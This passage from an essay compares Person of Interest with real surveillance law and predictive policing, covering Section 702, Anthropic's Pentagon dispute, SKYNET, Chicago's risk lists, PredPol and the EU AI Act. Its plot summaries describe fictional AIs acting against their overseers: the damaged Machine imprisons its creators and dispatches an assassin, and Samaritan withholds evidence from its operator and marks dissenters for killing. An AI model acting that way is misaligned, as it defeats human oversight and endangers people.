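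Section 702 survived much longer. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that under it, the attorney general and the director of national intelligence submitted their procedures to a special court once a year. If the court approved them, the agencies could target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each. Michigan Public (2026) put the number targeted at hundreds of thousands a year. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the information collected.

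Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it by ten days and then, as The Washington Times (2026) reported, by another 45, while the Senate declined to take up a three-year renewal that the House had passed. The main dispute was whether agencies should need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American's communications. According to *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, published by EPIC, a privacy group that wanted reform, Republican leaders would not allow votes on such changes. The law then lost much of its Democratic support because President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political loyalist, to lead the intelligence agencies temporarily. It lapsed on 12 June.

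The surveillance continued because the court had approved another year of it in March and the law lets existing orders remain in force until they expire. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gave the final date as 17 March 2027. After that, the government will generally have to show a judge probable cause for each target, unless Congress acts.

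In November 2026, the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the newly elected Congress took office. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes one plan to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. Wyden, who had fought TIA in 2003, opposed renewal without major reforms and told Sledge that he had never felt so close to getting them.

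### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Section 702 governs how the government collects messages, while a dispute that began in early 2026 concerns what it may do with data once artificial intelligence can read all of it. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. The government insisted on the right to any lawful use. It refused any restrictions, as Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*.

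A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal". But Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the law lets the government buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. AI could then assemble these scattered, individually harmless facts into a picture of anyone's life, "automatically and at massive scale". If that counts as mass surveillance, a promise to obey the law does not rule it out. DARPA had conceded much the same point about TIA in 2003, when it wrote of the "practical obscurity" of scattered records.

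In March, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, cancelled its contracts and began removing Claude from its systems. A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision by two votes to one on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic denied having a back door or remote "kill switch". The majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, which gave it enough control to count as a risk, whatever its motives. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, wrote that Congress had not meant the law to punish a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits on its product.

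Finch could limit what officials did with the Machine because he built the limits into it without asking for their consent, whereas Anthropic put its limits in a contract that the customer could read and refuse.

In August, a court in California had set aside a similar designation made under a different law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear its case. The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, judged that the court would probably agree, since it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

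## Predicting violence in the series and in real policing, 2011 to 2026

The series assumes a far greater ability to predict violence than any real agency has achieved. The Machine's numbers are almost always right, but Finch and Reese still investigate each one before they act.

Late in the series, in "SNAFU" (May 2016), the Machine makes false predictions. Finch restarts it after it has been damaged, and it produces 30 numbers at once. One leads Reese to a student who phoned in a bomb threat to get out of school. Another leads Fusco to a supposed killer who is only performing in a play. The Machine can still recognise violence, but it has lost the context it needs to tell whether the violence is real. It classes Finch and Root as threats, locks them in a train carriage and sends an assassin after Reese. Finch fixes it by showing it all the people the team has saved.

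The team also dismisses the number of Jeff Blackwell, a former convict who seems harmless. One of Samaritan's agents then recruits him, and later in the season he fatally shoots Root. The episode therefore has both a false positive (a person wrongly flagged by a prediction) and a warning that comes too early for anyone to understand. It presents such errors as a malfunction that Finch can repair, but real systems make them even when they are working normally.

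### Samaritan

Samaritan, the rival system that Greer switches on at the end of the third season, skips the investigation. In its first moments, according to Gizmodo's *Person of Interest Shows Us What Techno-Fascism Really Looks Like*, it labels people "deviant" for looking at pornography, criticising the government or downloading pirated films, all of which the Machine would ignore, and then lists deviants to kill. Gizmodo's *How Person of Interest Became Essential Science Fiction Television* added that the Machine produces a number only when there is a threat, whereas Samaritan acts before there is one.

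Reese can clear a suspect by finding that there is no plot, but if Samaritan kills someone years before any plot, nobody can ever check whether its prediction was right. In "Control-Alt-Delete" (January 2015), Control, the official who runs the government program, asks to see a suspected terrorist's laptop, and Samaritan refuses. She tracks the man to Canada, where he tells her that he only wrote some software for an anonymous company. She kills him, though she has begun to doubt Samaritan.

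The series also shows Samaritan preventing crime on a scale that Finch's small team never could. In "The Cold War" (December 2014), Samaritan stops all crime in New York for a day, then lets crime surge to force the Machine into a meeting. Nolan told Gizmodo, in *Person Of Interest's Creators Had To Fight For The Show*, that the story would be "a lot more complicated" than a good AI against an evil one. He said Greer had spent his life fighting fascism and had concluded that "humans make terrible rulers".

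In 2014, Plageman explained the contrast to the EFF researcher by asking what would happen if someone built a machine without the sympathy for humankind that Finch supposed his had. The show therefore treats the choice between the two systems, which both predict well, as a choice between values. It hardly considers a well-meaning system that predicts badly, although police departments have been buying that kind.

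### Why accuracy is hard

Suppose a city has 8 million people, and 1,000 of them will be involved in a killing, as killers or victims. A system correctly flags 99 percent of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else.

- Correct flags: 0.99 × 1,000 = 990
- Wrong flags: 0.01 × 7,999,000 = 79,990
- Share of flags that are correct: 990 ÷ (990 + 79,990) = 1.2 percent, or about one in 82

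People who will not be involved in a killing outnumber those who will by about 8,000 to one, so if the system wrongly flags even a small share of them, its false alarms will far outnumber its correct predictions. The list would be so long that Finch and Reese, at one case a week, would need more than 1,500 years to investigate everyone on it.

Catching the last ten people would barely help, because the share of flags that are right depends mostly on how often the system flags the wrong person. For nine flags in ten to be right, the system could list only 110 wrong names alongside the 990 correct ones, so it could wrongly flag only about one person in 73,000.

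The Machine gets around this by working out what people intend. Nolan admitted to Smithsonian magazine that this part of the show was still science fiction. Even a machine as smart as a person might predict wrongly, since people who plan a killing can lose their nerve, and others kill without planning to.

### SKYNET

The same arithmetic applied to SKYNET, an NSA program that scored phone users in Pakistan by their movements and calls in order to find al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept published documents from Snowden about the program in May 2015. They date from about 2012 and describe phone records covering some 55 million people. The software learned patterns in known couriers' behaviour, such as where they travelled and how often they swapped SIM cards, and gave high scores to people who behaved similarly.

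The agency had only seven known couriers for training and testing the software. By its own figures, a version that missed half of the couriers wrongly flagged 0.18 percent of other users, and an improved version wrongly flagged 0.008 percent. At those rates, the two versions would wrongly flag about 99,000 and 4,400 people in a population of 55 million. Neither rate is very reliable, because seven couriers are too few to show much about couriers in general.

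One of the highest scores belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The NSA's slide listed him as a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who meets militants may well travel and use a phone much as a courier does, but reading his articles would show the difference. The published documents do not connect any score to a particular drone strike, and the program's fate is secret.

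### Chicago's list

From 2012, Chicago's police used a series of models to predict who would become a "party to violence", meaning the victim or the offender in a shooting. These predictions were closer to Finch's irrelevant numbers. The work received $3.8 million in federal grants, according to the Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020).

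The research institute RAND evaluated the first version in *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016). That version counted how many people arrested with a given person had later become homicide victims, and how many people arrested with those associates had. It gave more weight to recent arrests. The method is much like the NSA's contact chaining, with arrests in place of phone calls.

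In March 2013, after some vetting by hand, Chicago police put 426 people on their Strategic Subject List. The model had estimated their risk of being killed, not of killing anyone, but the police called them "persons of interest". The list did not show which of them were dangerous and which were only at risk. In the series, Finch and Reese also start without knowing whether someone is a threat or a victim, but they have one person to watch, and they keep watching until they find out.

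Over the following year, 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims were people on the list. Those on it were 233 times as likely as the average Chicago resident to become homicide victims, but their risk that year was still only 0.7 percent.

Headquarters gave district commanders almost no guidance on how to use the list, and more than two-thirds of the presentations that Saunders and colleagues observed at the department's management meetings did not mention it. Most commanders just told officers to make contact with the people on it. Contact increased, but the researchers found no effect on anyone's chance of becoming a victim.

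They did find that people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as similar people off it to be arrested for a shooting, though the numbers are small, with nine arrests among people on the list and five in the matched group. The model was built to find likely victims, but the police said the arrest rate was higher because they had looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting.

By the time RAND's evaluation appeared, the police were using the fifth version, and neither they nor RAND evaluated versions two to five. The Illinois Institute of Technology, which built the models, said that 29 percent of the 400 people ranked highest by an improved version went on to take part in gun violence over the next 18 months. This figure comes from the developer, but if it is correct, it would be a great advance.

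Meanwhile the program had grown, and 399,412 people had a score in July 2018. The police scored everyone arrested in the previous four years, whether or not the arrest was for violence. A gunshot victim with no arrests got no score. The Chicago Office of Inspector General found that the scores had not been updated from August 2016 until January 2019. One district commander guessed that about 95 percent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but 16.3 percent were listed as confirmed gang members in the department's data.

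Every sworn officer could look up the scores, and some arrest reports included them, so prosecutors and other agencies could see them too. The models counted arrests whether or not they led to convictions, so an arrest could raise a person's score even if a court later acquitted him. He had no obvious way to contest the score. Police could visit a person with a high score to warn him, and he could then face harsher charges if he was later arrested.

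The police shut the program down on 1 November 2019. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, complained that the databases had been secret and disproportionately covered people of color. The inspector general noted that the racial and other demographic makeup of the scores matched that of arrests in Chicago. The match doesn't answer the complaint, because arrests depend partly on where the police choose to look.

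### Offering help instead

Later research in Chicago makes a much better case for prediction. *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a model trained on police records for almost 644,000 people to predict who would be shot. Of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk, almost 17 percent were shot within 18 months, 106 times the average rate.

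But about 415 of the 500 did not. That makes the prediction a very good basis for offering people a job, though it would be a terrible one for treating them as suspects. Saunders and colleagues had similarly argued of the earlier list that false positives matter less when the resulting action is harmless and cheap, but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive.

The model also estimated risk accurately across demographic groups, which counts against the view that police data always produce biased predictions. This may be partly because it predicted who would be shot, and a gunshot wound is likely to enter the records wherever it happens, while an arrest depends on an officer making it. Heller and colleagues still argued that legal, ethical and practical barriers should keep such predictions out of law enforcement.

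A program called READI Chicago tested the effects of offering men up to 18 months of subsidised work together with cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to slow down and reconsider before acting. According to NBER's *Combating Gun Violence with Job Opportunities and Therapy*, an algorithm using police data chose some candidates, outreach workers who knew the neighbourhoods chose others, and the rest were leaving jail or on parole. Researchers then randomly assigned 2,456 men to the program or a control group.

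Both the algorithm and the people were good at finding men in danger. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Kapustin and colleagues, 2023) reports 11 shooting and homicide victimizations per 100 men in the control group. But the program had no statistically significant effect on the study's main measure, an index of serious violence.

The outreach workers' referrals did better, with large falls in shootings and homicides. Bhatt and colleagues found that these falls were concentrated among the men whom the algorithm also rated as high risk, and suggested that human and algorithmic selection may work better together. This result comes from one part of the trial, so it needs to be replicated. In Chicago, someone in the neighbourhood had picked out the men with the most promising results, whereas in Finch's arrangement the Machine chooses and the people follow.

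### Forecasting places

Other systems forecast where crime will happen, which seems less intrusive because the forecasts don't name anyone. The best known came from PredPol, a company that renamed itself Geolitica in 2021. Its software used reports of past crimes to make daily predictions of where and when particular crimes were most likely. Police were meant to patrol those places, since seeing an officer may deter a burglar.

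The main evidence for predictive policing is a field trial published in 2015, *Randomized Controlled Field Trials of Predictive Policing*. The algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as a crime analyst who used the usual maps and intelligence. Patrols that followed the algorithm's forecasts reduced crime by an average of 7.4 percent, while patrols that followed the analyst's had no significant effect. If that result held elsewhere, police could reduce crime without adding officers.

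But Mohler (2015) disclosed in the paper that he and a co-author had founded PredPol, and that five of the authors owned stock in it. Saunders and colleagues discussed the trial alongside another experiment, in which a different prediction program had not reduced property crime compared with ordinary crime mapping. They could not tell whether the method had failed or the police had not carried it out properly.

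PredPol's accuracy is difficult for outsiders to test because, when an officer visits the predicted place and nothing happens, the forecast may have been wrong or the officer may have deterred the crime. The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) avoided this problem by excluding every location the police had visited. Of 38 police departments The Markup had investigated earlier, only Plainfield, New Jersey's supplied enough patrol data.

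The remaining 23,631 predictions, from February to December 2018, each covered one type of crime in one place during a police shift of more than eleven hours. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) found that fewer than 100 matched a crime that was later reported, a success rate of less than half a percent. For burglary, the rate was 0.1 percent.

Plainfield, with about 54,000 people, received around 80 predictions a day, but its worst day in the period had only 22 reported crimes of any type. Most of these failures were therefore inevitable, even for a perfect forecaster. The test also left out unreported crimes, which make up more than half of the total nationally. It shows that the predictions were of little practical use in Plainfield, but it did not compare the software with an analyst or with chance, so it can't show whether the algorithm was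 better than the alternatives.

Captain David Guarino of the police department there told The Markup that he didn't believe officers had used the software often, "if at all", and that the money could have gone to a summer mentoring program for children instead. The first year's subscription had cost $20,500. None of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that had resulted directly from a prediction.

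A wrong forecast can also do harm if officers act on it. In 2021, The Markup and Gizmodo found that the software disproportionately targeted low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods across the 38 cities. Biased patrols are only one possible cause. Surveys suggest that Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely to report crimes, so a system that learns from reports may send more police to their streets even when crime is equally common elsewhere. Residents then encounter more officers looking for predicted crimes that, at least in Plainfield, almost never happened.

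Newark, also in New Jersey, used crime data differently. An analysis found that many serious assaults happened in vacant lots. Local groups turned some lots into well-lit green spaces, and a housing organisation used the results to decide where to build. This did not require forecasting crime for a particular shift, and an error in the analysis would have led to an unnecessary green space.

Geolitica closed at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology company, hired its engineers and took over its customers, but said it had not bought the code that predicted crimes. SoundThinking already had its own forecasting product, having acquired a competitor, HunchLab, in 2018.

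### New projects and the European ban

Government interest in predicting individual violence continued after Chicago's list. In April 2025, the campaign group Statewatch disclosed that the UK Ministry of Justice had been researching how to identify people likely to kill. The ministry first called this the "Homicide Prediction Project" and later gave it a blander name about sharing data to improve risk assessment. The project involved police and ministry records on at least 100,000 people.

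Statewatch said the data covered people without convictions and included sensitive details about mental health, addiction and self-harm. The ministry replied that it had used data only on convicted offenders, that the work was purely research into the risks posed by people on probation, and that it would publish a report. Probation officers already have to judge whether someone under their supervision is dangerous, so a better estimate could be useful. But if the data did include victims and people who had sought help, that could discourage others from going to the police or a doctor.

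Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality assessment to judge the risk that a person will commit a crime. The ban does not apply to software that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The Act also does not cover systems used only for national security.

The word "solely" matters because a police force could argue that its officers make the final decision, or that a list like Chicago's relies on arrests and not just on a profile. The ban does not cover predicting only who will become a victim, and it generally does not cover forecasting where crimes will happen. Samaritan's labelling of people as "deviants" is close to what the law describes. The Machine would be easier to defend because it looks for signs of an actual plan, and the national security exemption could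 cover its relevant numbers.

Britain, which has left the EU, is not bound by the ban. In August 2025, its government announced £4 million to begin developing an AI-assisted crime map of England and Wales. The map is meant to show where crimes such as knife attacks are likely to happen, and the government wants it running by 2030.
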